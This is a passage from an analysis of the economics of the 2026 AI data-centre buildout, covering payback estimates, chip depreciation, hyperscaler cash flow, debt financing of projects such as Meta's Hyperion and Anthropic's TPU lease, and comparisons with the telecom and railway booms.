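Shortening the chips' life from five years to three raises the total by 43 per cent, while raising the return from 10 to 12 per cent adds only 7 per cent. The total also depends on the mix of spending. Short-lived equipment has risen from half of Microsoft's capex to about 75 per cent in a year, according to 卜. With that mix, $1 trillion of spending would need $227 billion a year if the chips last five years and $331 billion if they last three.

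These sums leave out the cost of electricity and the much smaller cost of staff. At $40 billion per GW, $1 trillion buys 25 GW of data-centre capacity, which would use $10–30 billion of electricity a year, depending on the local price.

Each further year of spending requires additional revenue to repay it. If companies spent $1 trillion a year for five years, they would need about $1.1 trillion of yearly revenue by the end if chips lasted five years. If chips lasted only three years, they would need about $1.0 trillion, because the chips from the first two years would already be worthless. But only three-fifths as many chips would be working, so each would have to earn about 50% more.

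Only part of what customers pay for AI reaches the owners of the data centres. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure. If every lab spent the same share, they would need about $370 billion in yearly sales to pay the owners $215 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together are taking in about $131 billion a year, so much of the rest has to come from other cloud customers and from businesses such as Meta's advertising.

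Amazon's accounts give an early indication of the return. Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was $6.4 billion more than a year earlier, an increase of about $26 billion at a yearly rate. The whole company spent roughly $116 billion on property and equipment in the year to September 2025 and $211 billion in the following year. The extra profit, before tax, equals 22 per cent of the earlier sum or 12 per cent of the later one. The comparison is crude because some of the money went on warehouses, part of the profit came from older machines, and many of the newest chips are not yet running. Still, it suggests that the investment is earning a reasonable return so far, provided that Amazon's chips last as long as the company assumes.

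### Published payback estimates

The best-known calculation of this kind is *AI's $600B Question*, which David Cahn of the venture-capital firm Sequoia published in June 2024. Cahn took Nvidia's expected data-centre sales, then about $150 billion a year, and doubled them to cover buildings, electricity and other costs. He doubled the result again, to $600 billion, because the companies that rent the chips also need a profit margin, which he put at half of their sales.

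Cahn's figure is the total revenue that one year's purchases must generate over their whole life, and it doesn't account for how long investors wait to be repaid. It becomes a yearly requirement only if companies keep buying the same amount each year. The same formula gives nearly $1.4 trillion for the roughly $340 billion of Nvidia sales that Wall Street expected for 2026.

In September 2025 the consultancy Bain estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to support $500 billion of yearly capex, and would fall $800 billion short. Bain based the $2 trillion on its judgement that cloud companies can sustain capex of about a quarter of their revenue. Its 2026 figures, which The National reported, use the same ratio and put the revenue needed to support $1.5 trillion of annual spending by 2031 at $6 trillion. The largest spenders are already far above that ratio,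 with third-quarter capex of about 39 per cent of revenue at Amazon, 40 per cent at Alphabet, 49 per cent at Microsoft and 54 per cent at Meta.

JPMorgan's estimate, from November 2025, is much lower. The bank calculated that AI would need about $650 billion of extra revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn 10 per cent on the $5.1 trillion or so of investment it then expected by 2030. That revenue is about 13 per cent of the investment each year, which is enough only if the average asset lasts about 16 years. A 16-year life is plausible for a mixture of buildings and power plants but not for chips, unless the cost of replacing them is counted elsewhere. If chips last five years and the mix of assets is as in the table, earning the same return on $5.1 trillion would take about $1.1 trillion of revenue a year.

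Gartner (2026) made the most pessimistic recent estimate. It calculated in October that data-centre owners would need a total of $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn 12 per cent. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reported that Gartner expects them to receive no more than $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. Customers would spend more than $3.6 trillion on AI, but Gartner thinks at most 30 per cent of their spending would go towards the data centres. Hong puts total AI revenue at $4.4 trillion by 2030. That figure is consistent with the others only if it refers to 2030 alone, because 30 per cent of $4.4 trillion is $1.3 trillion, well below $3.6 trillion.

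Much of the gap between the revenue Gartner says owners need and the revenue it expects seems to come from its deadline. The firm expects $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 to 2030, so requiring $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 means owners must recover the full cost of machines they have only just installed. If spending instead rises steadily from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, chips last five years, and each purchase earns back its cost plus the same 12 per cent return over its own life, owners would need about $4.1 trillion by the end of 2030, excluding power and staff costs. That still exceeds the $3.6 trillion Gartner expects, but the gap is about a tenth as large. The remaining revenue would have to arrive after 2030, and Gartner does not expect owners to reach a 12 per cent return before the end of 2032.

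| Estimate | Spending to recover | Revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| Cahn, 2024 | One year of data-centre costs, $300bn | $600bn over the equipment's life |
| Bain, 2025 | $500bn a year by 2030 | $2tn a year |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | About $5.1tn by 2030 | $650bn a year, indefinitely |
| Bain, 2026 | $1.5tn a year by 2031 | $6tn a year |
| Gartner, 2026 | $7.5tn from 2025 to 2030 | $8.5tn in total by 2030 |

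The requirements differ so widely partly because Cahn and Bain count what final customers pay, while Gartner counts what data-centre owners receive. None of the three estimates shows that revenue will fall short.

### How long the chips last

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argues that the hyperscalers overstate their profits by assuming that their chips will last longer than they will. In November 2025 he estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

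FactSet (2026) puts the five American hyperscalers' spending on processors and servers at $380 billion in 2026, about 60 per cent of their capex. Depreciating that over six years gives a charge of $63 billion a year, while depreciating it over three gives $127 billion. The difference, from a single year's purchases, is almost as much as Amazon's and Alphabet's combined operating profit in the third quarter. The total charge is the same either way, so assuming a longer life only postpones the cost. But while a company buys more each year than the year before, the postponed costs keep growing and its profits keep looking better than they are.

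Changing the chips' assumed life in the accounts does not change the cash a company has spent. Payback depends on how long the chips earn money, and the evidence so far favours the companies. In July FactSet agreed with Goldman's analysts that older Nvidia chips still rented well, and found that second-hand prices were holding up. In September Oracle's chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that customers had renewed or taken over every GPU contract that expired in the latest quarter, at prices 20 per cent higher than before, according to 卜. Most of those chips were at least four years old. Oracle's GPUs were in use 97.9 per cent of the time.

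Oracle's figures cover only the contracts that ended in one quarter. Chips that are four years old in 2026 date from before the boom, when companies bought far fewer, and they are renting well during a shortage. The chips that companies are buying in 2026 will reach that age in 2030, when there will be many more four-year-old chips and memory makers may have caught up with demand.

An owner has a reason to keep an old chip running as long as it rents for more than its electricity costs. Electricity for an H100 and its share of the cooling costs roughly 10 to 40 cents an hour, while the chip rented for about $2 an hour in 2024. If the site is short of power, the owner may replace the chip sooner, because the GB200 generation provides about three-quarters more compute per megawatt. In 2026 chips have been scarcer than power, which helps explain why the old ones are still in use.

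Chips that keep working for years may still earn less each year, however. Suppose the chips in the $1 trillion example last five years but their rent falls by 30 per cent every year. To earn the same 10 per cent return, they would have to bring in $298 billion in the first year instead of $176 billion. Including the buildings, the first-year requirement would be $337 billion, which is more than if the chips earned a constant rent for three years and then nothing. Today's profits could therefore be too high, as Burry argues, even if companies keep their chips running longer than he expects.

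### Capex overtakes cash from operations

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses produced. Epoch AI found, using regulatory filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, that capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70 per cent a year, while operating cash flow grew about 23 per cent. If those trends continued, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moves that estimate to between the second and fourth quarters, and seasonal adjustment delays it by about one quarter.

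The table compares each company's trend with its actual free cash flow for July to September, or June to August for Oracle. Oracle's figure is from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026), and the others are from 卜.

| | Free cash flow | When capex would overtake operating cash flow on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5bn | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1bn | First quarter of 2027 |
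| Oracle | −$5.4bn | Already had |
| Meta | −$2.1bn | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6bn | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Total | −$31.5bn | Third quarter of 2026 |

The group's free cash flow turned negative on schedule, but Alphabet's and Meta's did so early. Alphabet's was negative for the second quarter in a row (정, 2026, *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*). Part of the latest shortfall was unusual, because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of TPU systems to sell. Microsoft's surplus makes its finances look stronger than they are, because the company relies more than the others on finance leases, which add data centres without initially appearing in cash capex.

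A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, and Amazon's operating margin was the highest in its history in the same quarter. But the shortfall means that further growth in capex depends on savings, borrowing or new shares. If both of Epoch AI's trends continued from the crossing point, 28 per cent of capex would have to come from those sources after one year and 48 per cent after two. If capex grew by only 37 per cent, which is Fitzgerald's guess for the four largest spenders in 2027, the share after one year would be 10 per cent.

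The companies are already raising money. FactSet calculates that new debt rose from 9 per cent of the five companies' capex in their 2024 financial years to 32 per cent in the 12 months to mid-2026, taking their total debt to about $700 billion. In June Alphabet announced an $84.75 billion share sale, the largest ever by a listed company, although $40 billion of it was mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards. In the third quarter it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). That was more than four times the quarter's cash shortfall, so Alphabet was raising money before it needed it. Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities, and is creating a new class of shares that it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative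 free cash flow club*).

S&P expects six companies, these five and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Arete Research, a London firm, expects the four largest to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate. That spending figure looks low, because the four will nearly reach it by the end of 2027 if they spend about $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027.

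### How Meta moved Hyperion to outside owners

A company can also avoid the initial cost by having someone else own the data centre. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, with about 2 GW of planned capacity, is the largest example. Van Nieuwerburgh describes its financing in detail.

Blue Owl paid about $2.5 billion for 80 per cent of a joint venture called Beignet, leaving Meta as a minority partner. In October 2025 Beignet borrowed $27 billion to pay for construction, so debt covers about 90 per cent of the $30 billion cost. Meta's four-year leases start in 2029, and it can renew them until the bonds mature in 2049.

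Lenders wanted 20 years of predictable payments, while Meta wanted to be able to leave if its needs changed. Meta's guarantee accommodates both by covering the shortfall if Meta leaves and the campus sells for less than a guaranteed minimum value. In a hypothetical case where Meta leaves in 2033, the minimum is $25 billion and the campus sells for $15 billion, Meta would pay the missing $10 billion. The lenders are therefore relying mainly on Meta's ability to pay, and the rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+, only one notch below Meta's own rating.

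The bonds yield 6.58 per cent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. One point on $27 billion is $270 million a year, or more than $5 billion by 2049, which Meta pays through higher rent. In return, the debt stays off its balance sheet, which helps its credit rating and share price.

Outside investors own most of Hyperion, but Meta still bears much of the risk of weak demand. The financing does not appear to cover the chips. It comes to $15 billion per GW, which is about enough for buildings and power supply. Equipping 2 GW with computers would cost Meta or another investor roughly $50 billion more.

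### Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip lease

Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced its $50 billion American buildout in November 2025. Outside lenders have since provided nearly that much for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the largest part, $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the systems for five years.
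2. A special purpose vehicle, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors led by funds that Apollo manages, along with Blackstone and several banks.
3. The vehicle buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

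The debt has three parts, called tranches. The $6 billion A1 tranche pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. The main tranche, A2, is $24 billion and pays 5.75 per cent. The $4.5 billion B tranche pays more, 8.5 per cent, because Broadcom does not protect it and its holders are repaid last.

Broadcom's backstop covers what A1 and A2 are still owed after a sale, up to a reported $29 billion. The table shows who would lose money if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding. The sale prices are illustrative, and the calculations exclude interest and legal costs.

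| The racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32bn | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5bn |
| $15bn | $15bn | Nothing | $4.5bn |
| Nothing | $29bn | $1bn | $4.5bn |

The debt will shrink as Anthropic pays rent. But a default would be most likely when demand for AI was weak, which is also when used racks would sell for the least.

The difference between 5.75 and 8.5 per cent suggests how lenders saw the risk. The extra 2.75 points a year would compensate them for a roughly 3 per cent chance each year of losing everything, or a higher chance of losing part of their money. Lenders probably expected smaller losses than that, since they also demand a reward for taking risk. Epoch AI points out that the difference reflects both Broadcom's support and A2's right to be repaid first, so it is an upper limit on the value of the support alone.

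Five project companies have also borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic's racks. Fluidstack will rent the 1.43 GW of IT capacity and supply it to Anthropic, and Google backs part of Fluidstack's obligations. At Lake Mariner, where the developer TeraWulf is building 378 MW with $3.2 billion of debt, Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

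Google's promise at Lake Mariner takes effect only when each lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings, which may be one reason the debt carries 7.75 per cent interest despite Google's support. Fluidstack's lease there initially lasts ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips, so the owners of the buildings will depend on demand for a second set of machines in the 2030s.

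### When suppliers invest in their customers

Broadcom and Google support these loans to sell more TPU systems. Suppliers in many industries lend to customers or guarantee customers' debts. This is ordinary vendor finance if the customer can repay from its own sales and would want the product on normal terms. For example, a tractor maker that lends a farmer the price of a tractor expects the farmer to repay the loan by selling the harvest.

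Vendor finance inflates apparent demand when the supplier's money pays for purchases the customer could not otherwise afford. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and owns a stake in the lab, but no money has yet come from outside customers.

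Suppliers are most tempted to trade chips for shares when chips are hard to sell. During a shortage, giving chips to a lab in exchange for shares means turning away another buyer who would pay $10 billion in cash. When chips are plentiful, the real cost is closer to the $2.5 billion. Supplier investment would therefore be a more worrying sign in a weak market than it is in 2026.

AI labs differ in how much they need investment from their suppliers. Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's computing capacity, but Anthropic's revenue has since grown well past its compute bill. OpenAI relies more on investors to pay for its orders, because its operating losses exceed its revenue. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave, which buys its chips.

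A backstop can bring a sale forward even though it gives the customer no cash. The supplier records revenue when it delivers the chips, and any loss on the guarantee comes years later. Investors who look only at sales would miss that risk.

These stakes also affect the suppliers' reported profits. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion pre-tax gain on its Anthropic investments in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it had $53.4 billion of other income, mostly from the same investments, compared with $27.5 billion of operating profit from all its businesses. But a fall in the value of Alphabet's stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic reduced its third-quarter earnings from $2.67 to $2.12 a share, according to 정's figures. A company can use gains on such stakes to pay for data centres only if it sells the shares or borrows against them.

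### Who loses if a lab stops paying

A lab's shareholders would normally lose money first. Anthropic's include Amazon and Alphabet, which are also two of its main suppliers of compute. Google is exposed in several ways because it owns part of Anthropic, expects at least $121 billion from it for hosting, designs the chips in the $34.5 billion lease and backs Fluidstack's rent.

The suppliers' losses depend on why the lab failed. If it lost its customers to a competitor, the competitor would need the compute, and the owners could rent out the same chips again, perhaps at little loss. Anthropic's takeover of xAI's spare capacity at Colossus 1 shows how quickly this can happen. If demand for AI fell generally, every owner would be looking for tenants at the same time, and each would lose the difference between its old contract and whatever rent it could still get.

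Oracle would be in the most difficult position of the hyperscalers. It has borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI, and in July S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Its future leases run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capex for the year to May 2027, according to FactSet. Oracle expects to collect about half of its contracted revenue within three years, so it would owe rent on many of the buildings long after its present customers' largest payments had ended. It has begun to reduce this risk by signing over $30 billion of AI contracts in the latest quarter that require no extra capital from it, because customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware.

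Landlords and their lenders could lose money even if the hyperscalers remained financially healthy. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a hyperscaler with too much capacity may move its work from rented buildings to those it owns. Debt commonly covers 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of a building, so a fall in value of 20 to 30 per cent would wipe out the landlord's stake, and lenders would bear any further loss. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that private credit funds, which lend money from investors such as insurers, will provide about $800 billion for data centres between 2025 and 2028. Some lenders plan to sell their loans on, which gives them less reason to check the borrower carefully.

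If revenue could not repay the spending, chip makers would keep the money from past sales, but they would lose new orders and might have to honour guarantees. Broadcom could lose orders and have to honour guarantees at the same time. Builders, power companies and memory factories that had expanded to meet AI demand would also lose business.

Gartner estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030. If chips are depreciated over five years and buildings over 20, the $7.5 trillion of spending it expects would have a remaining book value of roughly $4.8 trillion by then. Gartner's estimate is almost three-quarters of that value, so it indicates how much could be at risk but is a poor forecast of actual losses.

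### Whether lenders will keep lending

Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's deals that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, and the B lenders relied on Anthropic's credit without a guarantee. The labs now have far more revenue to support new contracts. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of systems through 2028.

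Credit tightened in the autumn. According to *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026), the Iran war and higher oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest level in more than 20 years by October, and the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates again. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default surged. CoreWeave's chief executive told employees that its contracts were more than enough to support its debt, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company's cost of capital was falling, though both have an interest in calming lenders.

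Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, told CNBC that CoreWeave was one of the riskiest parts of the buildout and that its troubles did not signal a general bust. But he expects further rate rises to put pressure on the more speculative borrowers. Demand for safer debt has weakened only a little. Investors offered 2.5 times as much as Amazon wanted for a $25 billion bond issue, compared with 3.2 times for its issue in March.

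Higher interest rates alone should not stop the strongest companies from building. Adding two percentage points to the interest rate raises the revenue needed to repay $1 trillion by about $15 billion a year, while shortening chip life by two years raises it by $92 billion. Four of the five hyperscalers have total debt no greater than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, so they could borrow much more before losing their credit ratings. Higher rates are more likely, at first, to widen the gap between these companies and the specialist clouds, which must pay more to borrow or find a guarantor.

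Epoch AI's view is therefore convincing for 2026 and probably for 2027, at least for projects with a hyperscaler or large chip maker behind them, but weaker for later years. If 20 GW cost as much per gigawatt as Anthropic's first lease, lenders would have to provide up to $690 billion, about as much as the five hyperscalers' total debt in mid-2026. If Broadcom backstopped the same proportion as in that lease, its maximum exposure could approach $600 billion before repayments. Lenders would have to decide how much a guarantee is worth when the same few companies have given so many.

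## Comparisons with past investment booms, and the case that this one is a bubble

When people call the AI buildout a bubble, they can mean that shares in AI companies cost more than future profits will justify, that companies are building more capacity than customers will pay for, or that the technology is of little use.

Share prices can be too high, companies can build too much, and a technology can lack real use, each without the others being true. Cisco was the leading maker of internet equipment in 2000. Its share price then fell by almost 90 per cent and did not regain its peak until December 2025, although the internet proved extremely useful and Cisco's profits grew several-fold. Companies can also build too much without share prices being too high, because private lenders pay for many data centres. Bitcoin mining has made money for data-centre owners, although critics think cryptocurrency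 has no real use.

Economists who suspect a bubble usually still think that AI is useful. In a conversation published in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), the former White House economist Jared Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble" but expected it to raise productivity significantly. Businesses' repeat purchases also suggest that the technology is useful. The dispute is mainly about share prices and capacity.

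### Investment as a share of the economy

In March 2026 Van Nieuwerburgh projected that the United States would invest about 2.8 per cent of GDP a year in data centres from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in any of the earlier booms he examined. By September he had raised the projection to 3.6 per cent and revised the historical figures.

| Average yearly investment, share of US GDP | March version | September version |
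|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | 0.7% |
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.2% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% |
| Highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.1% (1996–2003) |
| Simple average of the above | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| AI (2025–2032, projected) | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The March projection starts from a cost of $8.2 billion for a 200 MW campus. The 200 GW of announced and planned capacity equals a thousand such campuses, which would cost $8.2 trillion, or about $1 trillion a year over eight years. If GDP grows by 5 per cent a year, it will average roughly $36 trillion, so the spending would be 2.8 per cent of GDP.

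This assumes companies build everything they have planned. It also prices every site as an AI training campus, though some will run ordinary software. Building half of the 200 GW would cost $4.1 trillion, or 1.4 per cent of GDP, more than the telecom boom's share but less than the March figure for highways. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a shortfall could make existing data centres more valuable, because they would face less competition. Lenders who had counted on new sites opening on time could lose money.

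Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft, for a conference at the Brookings Institution, uses a more detailed model. It projects that 183 GW will open by 2032, 117 GW will open later and 227 GW will never open, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The model therefore already allows for 43 per cent of the capacity it considers never opening.

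The total still rose to $10.3 trillion because the new version includes money that builders spend by 2032 on sites that open afterwards, and because it assumes that the cost per gigawatt (GW) rises by 4 per cent a year. Van Nieuwerburgh explained the assumption about rising costs in an October interview, which 许 translated into Chinese in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. At a constant $41 billion per GW, 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. If builders added the same capacity each year, rising costs would bring that to about $8.6 trillion, leaving $1.7 trillion for the later sites. The larger total alone raises the share of GDP from 2.8 to 3.5 per cent, and slower assumed GDP growth accounts for the rest of the increase.

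In October Van Nieuwerburgh published another version. According to Greenstein's *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (2026), it puts the cost at nearly $9 trillion for 188 GW, or 3.2 per cent of GDP. At the same rising prices, 188 GW alone would cost $8.9 trillion, so the new total seems to leave out most of the spending on later sites.

Greenstein objects to treating any of these figures as a forecast. They are scenarios, which work out what follows from certain assumptions, and a forecast would also have to allow for prices, bottlenecks, politics and companies' reactions to one another. He finds it plausible that firms will build half of the October total. That would be 1.6 per cent of GDP a year, still a larger share than the telecom boom took.

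The historical figures are uncertain too. Between March and September, the estimate for electrification fell by more than half, while the estimate for telecoms rose by more than a third. Van Nieuwerburgh said in the interview that the estimates for different periods do not all use the same method, and that the railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. Long averages also hide the peaks. American railway investment exceeded 4 per cent of GDP in some years.

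Money already spent allows a firmer comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, capital expenditure by the four largest spenders equalled roughly 2.6 per cent of US GDP. This was above the average for the railway boom, although some of the money went abroad or to uses other than AI. Epoch AI estimates that computing investment within the United States was 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter, already above the average for the telecoms boom.

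### The telecom boom

The closest precedent for building too much of a useful technology is the telecom boom of the late 1990s. After Congress opened the American telephone market to more competition in 1996, companies spent more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, on fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks in five years.

During the telecom boom of the late 1990s, many companies relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Executives at UUNET, an internet carrier owned by WorldCom, made the claim, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in a 1998 report. Traffic had grown almost that fast in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that by 1997 it was only doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the claimed rate, but only about 16-fold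 at the actual rate. Carriers kept their traffic figures private, so a company with slower growth could assume that its competitors were carrying the rest.

Better technology then made the surplus larger. New equipment sent many colours of light down one strand of glass, so each fibre could carry dozens of times as much data. In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that carriers were using only 2.7 per cent of the installed fibre. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than the glass, so builders deliberately laid spare strands. But the price of long-distance capacity had collapsed, and the builders still owed what they had borrowed.

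Some of the apparent demand came from within the industry. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products. Global Crossing and Qwest, two of the new carriers, sold capacity to each other and booked the sales as revenue. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, owing about $41 billion, after admitting to accounting fraud. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history up to that time.

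The fibre stayed in use after the companies that laid it had failed or been sold. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5 per cent of Global Crossing for $250 million, and in 2011 another carrier, Level 3, agreed to pay about $3 billion for the whole company, including its debt. Traffic that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years, so demand eventually caught up with much of the supply. Cheap capacity also helped video services such as YouTube grow. Users and later owners received most of the benefits, and many of the original investors lost almost everything.

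### Railways that outlived their investors

Railway investors lost money on networks that lasted even longer. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament approved during the boom, but the rest became a large part of the national network.

The banker Jay Cooke sold bonds for the Northern Pacific, an American railway to the west coast, and the collapse of his bank set off the financial panic of 1873. The railway went bankrupt in 1875, finished its line in 1883 and went bankrupt again in 1893. By 1894, court-appointed managers ran about a quarter of the country's railway mileage. Freight trains still use much of the Northern Pacific's route.

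A railway can ruin its first owners and still be worth running. Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 6 per cent to build a railway that earns $3 million a year. It cannot pay the $6 million annual interest, so the lenders take over the railway and sell it for $40 million. The same $3 million a year gives the buyer a 7.5 per cent return.

### How far the likeness holds

Today's AI chips are in use, unlike most of the fibre in 2002. Oracle's GPUs are almost always busy, and chip rental prices rose in 2026. In the earlier boom, the price of long-distance network capacity was falling steeply well before the big carriers failed. The high use and rising prices are good evidence that companies have not yet overbuilt, but weaker evidence about sites that will open in 2028 or later, because internet carriers were also short of capacity in the mid-1990s, a few years before the surplus appeared.

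Claims about demand are easier to check than they were in the 1990s. Sellers supply the token counts, as they supplied the internet traffic figures then, but the largest AI companies also publish their revenue. Published accounts can still be fraudulent, as WorldCom's were, and its auditors missed the fraud.

The largest builders are also much stronger financially than the telecom companies were. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have other profitable businesses, while many of the new carriers had little income apart from the networks they were building. OpenAI and specialist clouds such as CoreWeave are more like those carriers because they depend on outside money to meet their commitments.

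Chips age much faster than fibre or track, so their owners lose more money if demand arrives late. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on data centres and the customers arrive five years late. Two-thirds of the money would have gone on computing equipment that was by then near the end of its life. The buildings and power supply would have about 15 of their 20 years left and be worth perhaps $250 billion. Owners of unused fibre could wait much longer before it lost most of its value.

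The short life of chips would also help end a surplus. If companies stopped buying and a fifth of the remaining chips wore out each year, capacity would fall by about half in three years. Rental prices could then recover sooner than the price of long-distance capacity did, but this would do little for owners whose chips had worn out by then.

The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 per cent of all investment-grade corporate bonds. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) puts AI debt issued by the start of October at about $450 billion. But debt still pays for a smaller share of this buildout than it did of the telecoms one. FactSet puts the share at about a third of the hyperscalers'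 capex, although that leaves out much of the borrowing by landlords and project companies.

### Roach's argument

In November, Stephen Roach, a former chief economist of Morgan Stanley, made a broad case for a bubble. Roach (2026), in *More to the Story than Nvidia*, accepts that AI is a technological breakthrough but argues that share prices assume unrealistic financial returns from it.

Roach begins with Van Nieuwerburgh's September figures, comparing $10 trillion of investment, or 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, with an average of 1.1 per cent in five earlier booms. He concludes that the buildout "won't happen". The average is correct, but it gives canals as much weight as railways. The projection is more than three times the average but about 60 per cent above the railway figure. Investment in a single technology has also exceeded 3.6 per cent before, at least briefly, as when British railway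 investment reached about 7 per cent of national income in 1847. Roach also uses the September total, although the October version had already lowered it.

If Roach is right that companies will not build on this scale, they will not create a $10 trillion surplus of data centres either. The main losers would be shareholders in Nvidia and other suppliers whose share prices depend on the orders. His comparison with GDP is therefore an argument that shares are too expensive, and gives little reason to think companies will overbuild.

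Roach is also concerned that the hyperscalers' free cash flow has turned negative, and that Alphabet's net debt issuance rose from about $11 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to more than $75 billion in the same months of 2026. He adds that AI is taking users away from Google's search business. The rise in borrowing is real, but the claim about search is harder to support. Clicks on Google's advertisements rose 8 per cent in the third quarter, and its cloud revenue doubled.

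Epoch AI considers financing unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. This suggests that companies can raise the money, just as telecom companies found plenty of lenders during their boom, but not that they will earn it back.

Roach also points out that seven large technology companies make up about 33 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 share index, while internet companies were only about 6 per cent of the American market in February 2000. But the seven include Apple and Tesla, and most of them earn large profits from phones, advertising or software, whereas the internet companies of 2000 were mostly young and unprofitable. Technology companies as a whole made up about a third of the index in early 2000, so the market's dependence on technology has changed less than Roach's figures suggest. Because the seven companies make up so much of the index, a fall in AI shares would still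 affect almost everyone who owns an index fund.

Local politics may slow construction too. Roach counts 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, of which voters approved 40 on 3 November. Construction could become harder in Texas, where OpenAI and its partners are building several large sites. EconoTimes reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants to pause new data-centre construction. Such restrictions would hurt suppliers and developers, but they would make a surplus less likely and could raise the value of sites already open.

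His final argument comes from a talk on AI that the economist Thomas Sargent, a Nobel laureate, gave in Shanghai. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses companies' investment to infer how much growth they expect from AI. Sargent used its method to work out how much productivity would have to rise to justify current share prices. He also used work by the finance professor Hanno Lustig to estimate the revenue that a $10 trillion buildout would require, and found both results unrealistically large.

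The required revenue is high but not obviously out of reach. On the payback assumptions used earlier, with chips that last five years, owners would need about $1.5 trillion a year by 2032 to recover $10.3 trillion of spending. The three largest cloud businesses now take in $440 billion a year. To add $1.5 trillion a year, they would have to grow by about 29 per cent annually for six years, roughly half their growth rate over the past year. The effect on productivity depends largely on how much work AI can take over, which is also where the economic models described earlier differ. If AI only assists workers, Sargent is probably right.

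### Warnings from central banks and international institutions

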